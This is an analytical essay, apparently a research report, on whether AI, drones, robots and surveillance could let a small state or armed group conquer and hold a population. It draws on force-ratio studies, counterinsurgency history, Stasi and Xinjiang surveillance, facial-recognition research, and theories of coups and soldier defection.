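As far as anyone has shown, AI played very little part in these campaigns. HTS trained its pilots with video games and put cameras on its drones so that the pilots could steer them remotely. Crews on the ground flew Azerbaijan's Turkish drones, so jamming the radio link was effective. The closest thing to an autonomous weapon in these wars was probably the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that Calcara and colleagues list among those used in Nagorno-Karabakh. The Harpy, which dates from around 1990, can find and attack an active radar without a pilot, but it does so by following the radar's signal.

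Sending many drones at once is not evidence of AI. Kunertova distinguishes cheap drones launched in large numbers, which some analysts call "fake swarms", from AI-enabled swarms. The armed groups succeeded with the cheap drones, other equipment that anyone could buy, and support from Iran or Turkey.

Drones steered by AI would have been harder to jam in Myanmar and would have let HTS train fewer pilots. But pilots were a very small part of HTS's manpower. If each of its 20 daily strikes needed a separate crew of five, which is a guess, replacing every crew with software would have saved 100 people, or 1% of the lowest estimate of HTS's strength, 10,000.

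A larger saving in manpower would require machines to do what the other 9,900 fighters did, such as entering towns, taking prisoners and guarding roads. No armed group has used machines for most of that work. AI might also have let HTS fly many more drones at once, if it could have paid for them. The extra drones would probably have made less difference in Syria than you would expect from the number of strikes, because Assad's army was already retreating faster than HTS could occupy the country.

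## How many people it takes to hold a population

When Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, almost everyone living there fled, so it did not have to govern them. Most conquerors have to govern people who stay, and they need soldiers and police to patrol the streets, guard power stations, search vehicles and protect anyone who cooperates. Military planners measure this need with the force ratio, the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, and a common rule of thumb is 20. By that rule, holding 10 million people takes 200,000 personnel, more than six times the highest estimate of HTS's own strength when it marched on Damascus. Unless machines can do most of this work, a small actor could win its battles and still be unable to rule a large country.

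### Where the rule of 20 came from

In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, Quinlivan (1995) argued that the size of a force sent to restore order should depend on the number of inhabitants, not the number of guerrillas. Guerrillas can appear anywhere, so the force has to protect and control civilians even where nobody is fighting. Quinlivan, who directed a US Army research centre at the think tank RAND, divided the total number of soldiers, paramilitary troops and police in each of several past operations by the population.

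| Operation | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after the surrender | 2.2 | Policing a defeated country |
| Cambodia, early 1990s | 2.2 | Supervising a ceasefire and an election |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 5.7 | Fighting Sikh militants |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | Preventing a civil war |
| Malaya, 1952 | 20 | Fighting communist guerrillas |
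| Northern Ireland, for over 25 years | 20 | Containing an armed conflict |

The first two forces had the same ratio but different amounts of control. In Germany, one American constable for every 450 civilians was enough to keep public order and restrain the black market. In Cambodia, the United Nations force was absent outside the large towns and could not have coerced or protected anyone on its own. The Germans had surrendered and hardly resisted, while the Cambodian factions still had armies. For comparison, the United States had about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people at the time.

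Brutality did not remove the need for a large force either. The Indian campaign in Punjab used about 115,000 personnel, even though human rights groups accused its forces of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions.

In 2003 Quinlivan used the figure of 20 per 1,000 residents to estimate that stabilising Iraq could take about 500,000 foreign troops. The US Army and Marine Corps then gave this ratio as a commonly accepted minimum in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual. It was based on only a few cases, which Quinlivan himself had called "suggestive rather than definitive". The cases show how many people governments used, which may be more or fewer than they needed. The foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, a US Army history, says the standard rests on questionable assumptions.

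### What the statistics show

In a 2011 article in *Security Studies*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule against 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War. He found no threshold at 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. The ratio was only loosely related to the result, and governments have won with much lower ratios and lost with higher ones.

A separate regression on past campaigns also suggests that a government's chance of success rises gradually with the size of its force. The estimated chance is 50% with 16 personnel per 1,000 residents and 75% with 40, so the rule of 20 would give only slightly better than even odds. In a country of 10 million, raising the chance from 50% to 75% would take another 240,000 personnel.

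Analysts working for the US Army have disagreed about whether to count inhabitants. Small Wars Journal describes one study that dropped the ratio of troops to civilians as a measure because it had no significant correlation with the outcome, and found that a high ratio of troops to insurgents correlated with success. In 2009 the Center for Army Analysis instead rejected troops per insurgent because the data on insurgents were unreliable, and adopted troops per inhabitant partly because military doctrine already used it.

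Comparing troop numbers with insurgent numbers doesn't give a consistent answer either. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016), a British defence ministry study of 34 conflicts found that outnumbering insurgents by ten to one gave a 47% chance of success, and that a hundred to one gave 77%. The institute analysed 83 cases itself and found that governments that outnumbered insurgents by more than ten to one nearly always won. These findings differ so much that they must depend heavily on which wars researchers include and how they estimate the number of insurgents.

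A weak correlation between troop numbers and success is not good evidence that a small actor could manage with fewer people. Governments tend to send more troops to wars that are going badly, so a study could find little correlation even if every extra soldier helped. An article published by the U.S. Army reasonably argues that having enough forces is necessary but not sufficient, noting that France won militarily in Algeria and still had to accept its independence.

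Some rulers have held populations with very few troops per inhabitant. In 1857 Britain had about 280,000 soldiers in India, most of them Indian, for perhaps 200 million inhabitants, or about 1.4 per 1,000. The East India Company could rule with so few because landlords and local officials did much of the governing. HTS had at most 1.5 fighters of its own for every 1,000 Syrians, but it had allies, and many Syrians were glad to see Assad go. Low ratios can work while most people accept the ruler, or at least obey somebody who does. But they leave few troops to spare when people rebel, as the company found in 1857 and Syria's new government found on the coast in 2025.

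### What a robot garrison would cost

Suppose a small actor needs 200,000 personnel to hold 10 million people, and each works 3,000 hours a year, or a little over eight hours every day. That comes to 600 million hours a year. Forethought quotes an estimate of $18 an hour for a humanoid robot, so robots could do this work for $10.8 billion a year. Forethought thinks mass production might lower the hourly cost to $1, which would reduce the total to $0.6 billion a year.

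At the higher price, replacing one soldier or police officer costs $54,000 a year. That is less than a rich country spends on a soldier, but much more than most armed groups pay a fighter. At the lower price, it costs $3,000, which could compete with militia wages in many poor countries. A small state could plausibly afford $0.6 billion a year, and so could a few armed groups that control oil or drug money.

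For a foreign occupier, the comparison with soldiers probably understates the savings, because soldiers need time at home after each tour. Quinlivan calculated that if an army keeps a third of its troops deployed on six-month tours, each soldier gets 12 months at home between tours. At that rate, keeping 200,000 soldiers in place takes an army of 600,000. Robots need charging and repairs but no home leave. If each could work 20 hours a day, about 82,000 would supply all 600 million hours.

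The calculation doesn't separately count robots that resisters destroy, or the people who supervise and maintain the rest. If one person can handle ten robots at a time, the garrison still needs 20,000 people. If one person can handle a hundred, it needs 2,000, which a fairly small armed group could raise.

All of these figures assume that a robot does as much work in an hour as a soldier does. If a robot takes three hours to do what a soldier does in one, the annual cost rises to $32.4 billion at the higher price and $1.8 billion at the lower one. A rich state might still pay that. The assumption fails more seriously if robots can't do some jobs at all.

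Guarding a warehouse or watching an empty road at night looks fairly easy to automate, but calming a crowd, searching a family's home or working out whether a witness is lying is much harder. If robots could do 80% of a garrison's work as well as soldiers and none of the rest, the small actor would still need 40,000 people, or four per 1,000 inhabitants, even if the robots were free. At 95%, it would need 10,000. Nobody knows the real percentage, but once robots are cheap it matters more than their hourly price, because people must still do the work robots can't.

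Crowded squatter settlements with no planned roads would also be harder to police. Quinlivan notes that American forces in Somalia had great difficulty controlling such settlements. Small drones could fly over them, but ground robots would have to get through them, and ground robots in Ukraine still struggle with rough terrain.

### Mechanised armies and insurgents

Armies have been replacing soldiers with machines for more than a century, so past wars offer some evidence on whether machines help to control a population. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, each involving guerrilla warfare and at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers won nearly 81% of these wars before the First World War but only 40% afterwards. For other states, the share fell from 80% to 33%. A draw, such as a settlement that gave the rebels part of what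 they wanted, counts as a failure for the government.

Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline mainly to mechanisation, which they measure by the ratio of soldiers to motor vehicles in an army. In their statistical tests, governments were more likely to lose if their armies were more mechanised, if they were foreign occupiers, or if their opponents had outside support. They found no evidence that rough terrain helped insurgents.

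Lyall and Wilson's explanation is that mechanised armies learn too little about the local population, a problem they call "information starvation". Nineteenth-century soldiers bought, requisitioned or stole most of their supplies from the people around them. They were often brutal, but they dealt with villagers constantly and learned who held power locally and who might change sides. A mechanised army gets its fuel and spare parts from far away, lives on large bases and needs many of its soldiers to operate and repair machines. It has fewer infantry to talk to people, so it knows less about who the insurgents are. If it then punishes the innocent along with the guilty, joining the insurgents may come to seem safer than staying neutral.

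Railways provide a partial test of this explanation, since they made armies less dependent on local supplies before trucks and tanks existed. Governments used railways in 22 of the 119 early wars and did worse in those than in the others, as the explanation predicts, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004 to examine how mechanisation affects an army's ability to gather intelligence. The 4th Infantry Division relied on armoured vehicles far more than the 101st Airborne did. But the divisions also faced different populations, which is an obvious weakness in the comparison. The 4th Infantry Division was based around Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, where any foreign army would have had trouble finding informers.

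The same problem affects the long-term trend. Anti-colonial nationalism spread over the same decades as trucks and tanks, and it gave people a reason to resist unrelated to vehicles. Lyall and Wilson tested several rival explanations, including democracy and outside support, but no dataset of this kind can fully separate causes that changed together.

Later research casts some doubt on the idea that mechanised armies do worse because they struggle to tell insurgents from civilians. If they were much worse at this, we would expect them to kill more civilians. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, found no relationship between mechanisation and civilian deaths in data from 1989 to 2016. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* reports that American and British armoured units had lower civilian casualty rates than units on foot. One suggested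 reason is that soldiers behind armour are safer and have more time to decide whether to shoot. A robot's operator would be safer still. These results concern civilian deaths, so Lyall and Wilson could still be right that mechanised armies lose more often, even if part of their explanation is wrong.

Cheap robots might avoid the main weakness of tanks, which is that an army with many tanks has few people to put on the streets. A small actor could put a robot that speaks the local language on every corner. Lyall and Wilson mention that in Vietnam, hamlets protected by US marines on foot were rated more politically reliable than similar hamlets under mechanised army units, because the marines were always there. Robots could always be there too, but they would not buy food in the market or share the villagers' danger, and nobody knows whether people would trust one enough to inform on a neighbour.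 The occupier might try to identify resisters through surveillance instead.

### Britain's air control of Iraq

In the 1920s Britain tried to hold Iraq with aircraft instead of a large garrison. It had taken the country from the Ottoman Empire during the First World War, and in 1920 it still had about 60,000 British and Indian troops there, or around 20 for every 1,000 of Iraq's roughly 3 million inhabitants. A large revolt broke out anyway, and suppressing it took more than 100,000 troops and cost about £40 million.

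Winston Churchill, who became colonial secretary in 1921, wanted a cheaper way to hold Iraq and backed a plan to put the Royal Air Force (RAF) in charge. Aircraft could bomb a rebellious tribe within hours, while infantry could take days or weeks to reach it. The RAF took command in October 1922 with eight squadrons. Most of the army's battalions left over the next few years, and annual British military spending in Iraq fell from more than £20 million in 1921–22 to a few million pounds by the mid-1920s.

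This was a real saving, but aircraft did not replace the whole garrison. Britain recruited several thousand local soldiers, known as the Levies, many of them Assyrian Christians. The new Iraqi state built up its own army and police, so Iraqi taxpayers took over part of the cost. The RAF also ran armoured cars and posted intelligence officers around the country to learn about the tribes and advise on targets. It bombed villages that had refused to pay taxes, but officials still had to collect the money in person.

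Bombing also failed to end some rebellions. Sheikh Mahmud, a Kurdish leader, controlled the town of Sulaymaniyah and survived repeated air attacks. Ground troops had to occupy the town in 1923 and again in 1924, and he did not finally surrender until 1931.

Britain could rely on aircraft partly because it left much of the governing to the landowning sheikhs and to Faisal, a prince from Arabia whom it had made king of Iraq in 1921. Modern drones can stay over a village far longer than a 1920s bomber and see much more. They could replace the pilots and perhaps some of the intelligence officers, but both groups were a small part of the manpower. Replacing the police, the Levies and the officials would take machines that can work on the ground among people.

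### Governing people and terrorising them

Force ratios apply to a ruler who wants the inhabitants to stay, work and obey. An actor that only wants to frighten, rob or get rid of them may need far fewer people. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) distinguishes conquest, taking something directly, from coercion, making its owner hand it over. An invader can also take land without its population by driving people out or killing them, or raid for property without holding the land.

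The German occupation of the Soviet Union shows that killing a population can take fewer people than controlling it. The Einsatzgruppen, the mobile killing units that followed the army east in 1941, had about 3,000 members. With the help of police battalions, other German forces and local collaborators, they murdered well over a million Jews. Germany used hundreds of thousands of soldiers and police to secure the occupied territory, and partisans still controlled parts of it. A small actor with many armed machines might therefore be able to empty a region of its people long before it could govern them.

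Gartzke, a political scientist, expects automation to direct more violence at civilians even when neither side sets out to kill them. He treats war partly as a test of how much each side is willing to suffer. If one side fights with robots, its enemy can destroy hundreds of them without hurting anyone, and that side can replace them. The enemy then has a reason to attack people instead, including the other side's leaders, allies and civilians. Gartzke cites Somalia in 1993, where the deaths of 18 Americans persuaded President Clinton to withdraw.

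The side that wins the robot battle has a similar temptation. Even after losing every machine, its opponent can build more instead of surrendering. The winner can then offer generous terms, destroy the factories or hurt people until they give in. In the Second World War, Britain and the United States planned to bomb military targets precisely, but they usually missed and began bombing whole cities. Gartzke concludes that technology meant to reduce casualties can end up increasing them.

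His argument is mostly theoretical, since no war has yet been fought without human combatants. One of his main examples is Japan's surrender in 1945, which he credits to the atomic bombing of civilians, but some historians think the Soviet declaration of war mattered as much or more. He acknowledges that precision weapons have reduced accidental civilian deaths in recent wars, and an occupier that hoped to govern would have good reason to keep using them carefully.

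Gartzke also sees one way automation could protect civilians. Victors have sometimes expelled or killed a population because its young men could fight again. If military strength comes from factories that need few workers, the winner can destroy or capture the factories and leave the people alone. But if robots also did the farming and mining, the winner would lose an economic reason to keep the inhabitants.

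Gartzke thinks conquest became less attractive in the twentieth century partly because occupation takes so much labour, and "heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control". Governments found it cheaper to let local dictators rule for them. He predicts that ground robots could patrol more cheaply and make direct occupation worthwhile again, which favours the concentration-of-power argument. He adds that a government able to control foreigners this way could also use the robots against its own people.

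This prediction, like the $0.6 billion garrison, assumes that robots can do a soldier's work on the street. Resisters would also adapt, and with few soldiers to shoot at, they could attack the technicians, interpreters and officials whom the robots still need. A large state could replace those people or protect them on distant bases, but a small actor with 2,000 specialists would have trouble replacing even a few hundred.

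## Finding and deterring resisters with surveillance

To protect the specialists who run its machines, a small actor has to find people planning attacks before they strike and deter others from joining them. Both require information about individuals, which rulers have mostly got from other inhabitants. If AI could get it from cameras, phones and messages instead, a small actor might need far fewer people than the force ratios imply.

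### Why rulers need informers

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas explains in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) why this information matters. Guerrillas look like everyone else. An occupier can respond with selective violence, which punishes particular people for what they did, or with indiscriminate violence, such as burning the nearest village after an ambush. Selective violence deters because a villager who stays out of trouble can expect the soldiers to leave him alone. Indiscriminate violence takes away that assurance and can drive him to the guerrillas, if they can protect him.

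To punish selectively, an occupier has to know who did what, and Kalyvas argues that the most effective way to find out is to ask the neighbours. He considers such denunciation central to nearly all civil wars, probably except those in which visible identities, such as ethnicity, already mark the two sides and neither side tries to win over the other's people.

People denounce their neighbours only if they expect to survive it. Where the occupier's soldiers leave at night, the guerrillas can come and kill the informer. Kalyvas therefore expects most selective violence where one side is clearly dominant but its enemies are still active, and very little where the two sides are equally strong. A small actor would get the least information in the places it can't patrol. Cameras and intercepted messages might help there because they don't rely on informers, whom guerrillas can intimidate, though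 guerrillas can still break the cameras.

Indiscriminate violence is common even though it often backfires. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that armies resort to it because it takes far fewer resources than selective violence, and that most of them eventually switch to selective violence. But indiscriminate violence doesn't always backfire. In 2009, Jason Lyall reported that insurgent attacks fell more in Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled than in similar villages that it had spared. This fits Kalyvas's theory if the insurgents were too weak to protect anyone. For the same reason, a small actor with overwhelming weapons might be able to use terror without it backfiring.

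### How many people a surveillance state employs

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees near its end, according to BStU, the agency that used to keep its files. Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS* puts the number of informers in 1989 at about 189,000, or one for every 90 citizens. Employees and informers together made up about 17 of every 1,000 inhabitants, close to the military rule of thumb of 20, although the informers had other jobs. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that the study behind the 189,000 figure found political ideology to be the informers' main motive, so an invader would struggle to find that many people who believed in its cause.

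The authorities in Xinjiang, the Chinese region that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, have far better technology than the Stasi had, but they also recruited enormous numbers of security staff. *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs* (Zenz, 2018), written testimony to the US Congress, draws on a count of job advertisements by Zenz and James Leibold. The regional government advertised 100,680 security posts in the year after Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016, thirteen times the annual average for 2009 to 2015. Most were for poorly qualified assistant police, who patrolled, staffed checkpoints and searched phones. In city centres they worked from small police stations 300 to 500 metres apart.

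Zenz estimates that this gave Xinjiang 478 police per 100,000 people, more than twice the national figure and slightly above East Germany's 453 in 1989. He assumes that the government filled three-quarters of the posts. That may be too high for the final year, since China Brief's *Chen Quanguo* found that a sample of 2017 recruitment drives for assistant police had filled only 63% of their posts. But the estimate also leaves out the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force with perhaps 70,000 troops or more in the region.

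Many of the recruits were Uyghurs. Assistant police earned about 4,700 yuan a month, about 50% more than workers in Xinjiang's small private businesses. Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, regard the jobs themselves as a way to keep the peace, as well as a way to get Uyghurs to police their own people.

In Urumqi, the regional capital, 1,000 people watched more than 160,000 cameras around the clock. With eight-hour shifts, each person on duty had to watch about 480 cameras, so software that spots faces or unusual behaviour would help a lot. But the city also had an estimated 86,000 officers, assistants and volunteers patrolling its neighbourhoods, and replacing every camera operator would have saved labour equal to about 1% of that patrol force.

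The political scientist Minxin Pei found a similar reliance on people in the rest of China. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he says the system depends more on labour and organisation than on facial recognition or big data. From local government yearbooks, he estimates that ordinary informants make up 0.7 to 1.1% of the population, not counting specialised informants the police recruit. Before politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target.

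| Place and type of worker | Number | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| East Germany, Stasi staff | 91,015 | 5.5 |
| East Germany, Stasi informers | 189,000 | 11 |
| Xinjiang, police of all ranks, 2017 | about 113,000 | 4.8 |
| Urumqi, neighbourhood patrols and volunteers | about 86,000 | about 25 |
| China, uniformed police | about 2 million | 1.4 |
| China, ordinary informants | 9.8–15.4 million | 7–11 |

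China has about as many informants per inhabitant as East Germany had, despite decades of better technology, but far fewer secret police. In The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), Pei estimates that the main domestic security agency has about 100,000 agents, whereas it would have 8.4 million at the Stasi's ratio of agents to inhabitants. Technology may explain some of the difference, but Pei attributes much of it to the Communist Party's ability to assign surveillance work to universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees. He acknowledges that outsiders know little about how China's high-tech surveillance works, so he could be underestimating its role.

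### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI suppresses unrest comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They used a database of events extracted from news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched nearly 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. These records let them track unrest and purchases every quarter in each prefecture, the administrative level below the province.

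Security agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in a prefecture's unrest led to an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases the following quarter. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology works, because the places with the most facial recognition often had the most unrest to begin with.

Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but isn't under anyone's control. Rain or thunder may keep people at home, while extreme weather may cause hardship that they protest about. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, so they combined it with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. An algorithm picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They could then check whether the same weather conditions that encouraged protest led to less unrest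 where the police already had more facial recognition.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of facial recognition reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, an increase of one standard deviation in the combined stock reduced it by half or more. Cameras without facial recognition made no detectable difference. Facial recognition bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools made no detectable difference either, which suggests that the result isn't just a sign of well-run local governments.

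Although the weather was random, police forces chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought more may also have become more repressive in other ways. The result hardly changed, though, when the researchers allowed for past police hiring. The estimate is also imprecise, and in the simplest version it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Reducing the weather's effect by a quarter doesn't mean a quarter fewer protests, and only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The findings are weak evidence about armed resistance to an invader. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

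Their finding on staffing is more directly relevant to the concentration-of-power argument. A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. Xinjiang, by contrast, expanded both its technology and its police. AI may save less labour where a government expects resistance, as an occupier would, than where most people already obey.

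### From watching people to arresting them

More surveillance can lead a government to rely more on arrests and less on public services to stay in control. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a dictator who can't tell supporters from opponents has to buy off everyone, for instance with public services. Once surveillance identifies the serious opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared Chinese counties as they introduced digital surveillance and found that arrests of activists and spending on public security rose, while provision of public goods fell.

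The technology that helps a government find resisters can also help them organise. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2023) includes both effects in a game-theoretic model where a government can repress people before they act. Dragu and Lupu conclude that technology may strengthen authoritarian control overall by making many kinds of abuse easier.

People also seem to resent digital surveillance less than in-person surveillance. In *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (2020), Xu reports an experiment with more than 500 Chinese students. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance did less damage to people's trust in each other and in the government. An occupier could benefit from this, though it starts with much less legitimacy to lose.

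Facial recognition can show where someone was, but not what they were planning. Reading everyone's messages might reveal plans, but until recently that took an enormous number of people. Language models remove much of the need for human readers. Lermen and colleagues reported in early 2026 that they could link anonymous online accounts to the people behind them. In their best test, they identified about two-thirds of the accounts, and 90% of their matches were right. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted help designing a system to track the travel of "high-risk" Uyghurs. Neither case shows that a model can identify someone who is planning an attack but avoids writing about it.

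### How many innocent people would the system flag?

Suppose an occupier rules a million people, of whom 1,000 are resisters. Its software flags 99% of the resisters and only 1% of everyone else, which would be extraordinarily good. It would still flag 9,990 other people along with 990 resisters, so only about 9% of the people flagged would be resisters.

If the occupier arrests everyone on the list, it punishes ten innocent people for every resister, and to the inhabitants this will look much like the indiscriminate violence Kalyvas warns about. If it instead follows everyone on the list, at Pei's five watchers per target, it needs about 55,000 people, or 55 per 1,000 inhabitants, nearly three times the rule of 20 per 1,000.

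A second test would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same accuracy, it would leave 980 resisters and 100 innocent people on the list, so 91% of the flags would be right. Cheap AI makes it practical to investigate 11,000 people a second time. But the mistakes would probably be related. A resister's brother calls him, visits him and perhaps shares his phone, so every test that uses this kind of data might wrongly flag the brother. An informer who knows both men could say which one is the resister.

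The occupier could also demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but then it would miss more resisters. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that AI forces autocrats to choose which of these weaknesses to accept. It describes "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control and then abruptly loosens it, and gives China as an example.

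A larger share of the flags is correct when resistance is more common. If 100,000 of the million people resist, the same software flags 99,000 of them and only 9,000 others, so 92% of the flags are correct. But the occupier then has 108,000 people to deal with. Pei thinks even China's system could be overwhelmed if another 1% of the population turned to protest or other activity the state wants to suppress.

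A ruler willing to punish innocent people can ignore most of this. According to a leaked Chinese government bulletin that journalists published in 2019, Xinjiang's policing software flagged about 24,400 people in four southern prefectures during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent about 15,700 of them to "education and training" in internment camps. Detaining so many people required camps, guards and a very large police force, which Xinjiang already had.

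### Starting without a state's records

China's surveillance software uses identity cards, household registers, police files and years of photographs. An invader has to bring, build or capture such records. Germany captured an excellent population register when it invaded the Netherlands in 1940, and the register helped the occupiers find Jews. Dutch resisters set fire to Amsterdam's register office in 1943 to stop this, but they destroyed only part of the files.

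A faction that takes over its own state would get the records, the cameras and the officials who run them, provided the officials keep working. A small state that invades a neighbour might find the servers wiped. An armed group fighting in its home region could be in a better position than either, because its members already know the families, but it would lose this advantage elsewhere.

An invader with surveillance equipment would still lack the organisation to recruit informants on China's scale. Pei thinks that countries can buy China's surveillance technology but can't import the Communist Party, whose reach into workplaces and neighbourhoods lets it recruit millions of mostly unpaid informants. Facial-recognition cameras also need constant cleaning to work well, and the people cleaning them would be easy targets.

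In 2022 Russia held the Ukrainian city of Kherson for about eight months and tried to control information there. It rerouted the city's internet traffic through Russian networks and searched people's phones at checkpoints. Residents still sent the Ukrainian army the locations of Russian troops, even though Russia is a large state and had a large army nearby. More capable AI might have helped Russia catch more of the informants, but it would have needed data on how they behaved before they began to resist.

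People can also avoid producing the data. Pei mentions wearing a mask and leaving one's phone at home. If nearly everyone carries a phone, a person without one may attract attention, so leaving phones at home works best when many people do it. A ruler could punish anyone who covers their face or has no phone, but only with enough people or robots on the street to enforce the rule.

Hidden loyalties are harder to detect. In *A Theory of Irregular War I*, Kalyvas (2006) distinguishes people's preferences from their behaviour. Someone who hates the occupier may cheer at its parades and praise it in every message because he knows a machine is reading them. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many people who took part. The better people think the surveillance is, the more carefully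 they will lie, and the less useful their words will be for predicting what they would do if the occupier looked weak.

Fear may still be enough for an occupier that only wants obedience. The occupier can even exaggerate how much it sees, a tactic that the Journal of Democracy article calls the "panopticon bluff". The bluff works until people notice that some resisters go unpunished, and after that the occupier has to catch resisters.

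## What changes when armed force no longer depends on human obedience

An occupier who knows where the resisters are still needs people to arrest them, and those people can refuse. Soldiers and police have brought down many rulers by refusing to fire, changing sides or staying in their barracks. Replacing them with machines that obey orders would remove this risk to the ruler, even if the machines fought no better than soldiers. How much a small state or armed group would gain depends on why rulers need supporters today and whether machines would remove that need.

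### Whom a ruler has to keep happy

Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientists Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, is a theory of government that assumes leaders want to stay in power. Their paper *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* defines two groups. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy the coalition may include millions of voters, while a dictator may need only a few hundred generals, police chiefs and businessmen.

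The theory predicts that leaders with larger coalitions put more effort into good public policy. A leader who needs the support of 500 officers can give each of them a house, but one who needs the support of ten million people can't afford to bribe them all, so he offers things they can all use, such as roads and schools.

In a simple version of the model, the government has revenue R, the selectorate has S members and the coalition has W members. A rival offers to share all the revenue among his own supporters, which would give each of them R/W. But he can pick them from anywhere in the selectorate, so someone who defects to him has only a W/S chance of being included. The expected gain from defecting is therefore R/W × W/S, or R/S, and the leader has to pay each supporter at least that much.

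Suppose a dictator has $1 billion a year, a selectorate of 100,000 and a coalition of 1,000. He has to pay each supporter $10,000, or $10 million in total, and keeps the other $990 million. He can pay them so little because they are easy to replace. If machines took over their work, he would save only 1% of his revenue. The main benefit would be safety, since a rival could not win the machines over by offering more money.

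Critics doubt that the theory works well for dictatorships. *Power Tool or Dull Blade* questions how useful the two concepts are where no formal institution decides how power changes hands. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) argue that the statistical evidence for the theory is biased because it leaves out relevant variables. The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that a dictator's senior supporters often have power of their own and may keep it after he falls. These are good reasons to distrust the theory's exact predictions, but they don't challenge its premise that no leader rules alone.

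### Why officers join a coup

Whether an officer abandons a ruler depends heavily on what he thinks the other officers will do. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are doing. He rejects comparisons to a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

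Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose in a coup. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), they joined the side they expected to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. That is why plotters have so often seized a radio station and announced that they had already won. If enough officers believe the announcement, they join the plotters and the coup succeeds.

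Uncertainty about obedience can stop a coup even when the plotters have more force. In August 1991, the Soviet officials who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev were much stronger than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they cancelled an attack on the parliament building at the last moment and soon gave up.

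The historian Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology, and notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana. When German officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive. The coup collapsed once it became clear he had survived. So the need for human obedience can also protect a tyrant, because it favours whoever soldiers believe in, or think their comrades believe in.

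### When soldiers refuse to shoot

The success of a mass uprising also depends on what soldiers choose to do. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. One of their explanations is that soldiers and officials are more willing to desert a government when its opponents aren't trying to kill them. Police who change sides during a peaceful protest also have less reason to fear that the protesters will shoot them.

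In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extended the data to 2019, covering 628 campaigns that sought to remove a national leadership, secede, or expel a foreign occupier or colonial power. Of those that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded. In Serbia in 2000, for example, security forces refused orders to fire on demonstrators. Larger movements seem to provoke more defections, partly because more soldiers know somebody in the crowd. Notes on the pair's later book, also called *Why Civil Resistance Works*, report that 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns led members of the security forces to defect.

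These figures don't prove that peaceful methods cause soldiers to defect, because people may be more willing to protest where they already suspect the army is wavering. Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns do better even after controlling for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength, but those controls don't include the troops' loyalty.

Both nonviolent and violent uprisings have recently become less successful. By Chenoweth's count, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded since 2010, compared with up to 65% of nonviolent ones in the 1990s. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Chenoweth's also includes campaigns for secession and against foreign rule.

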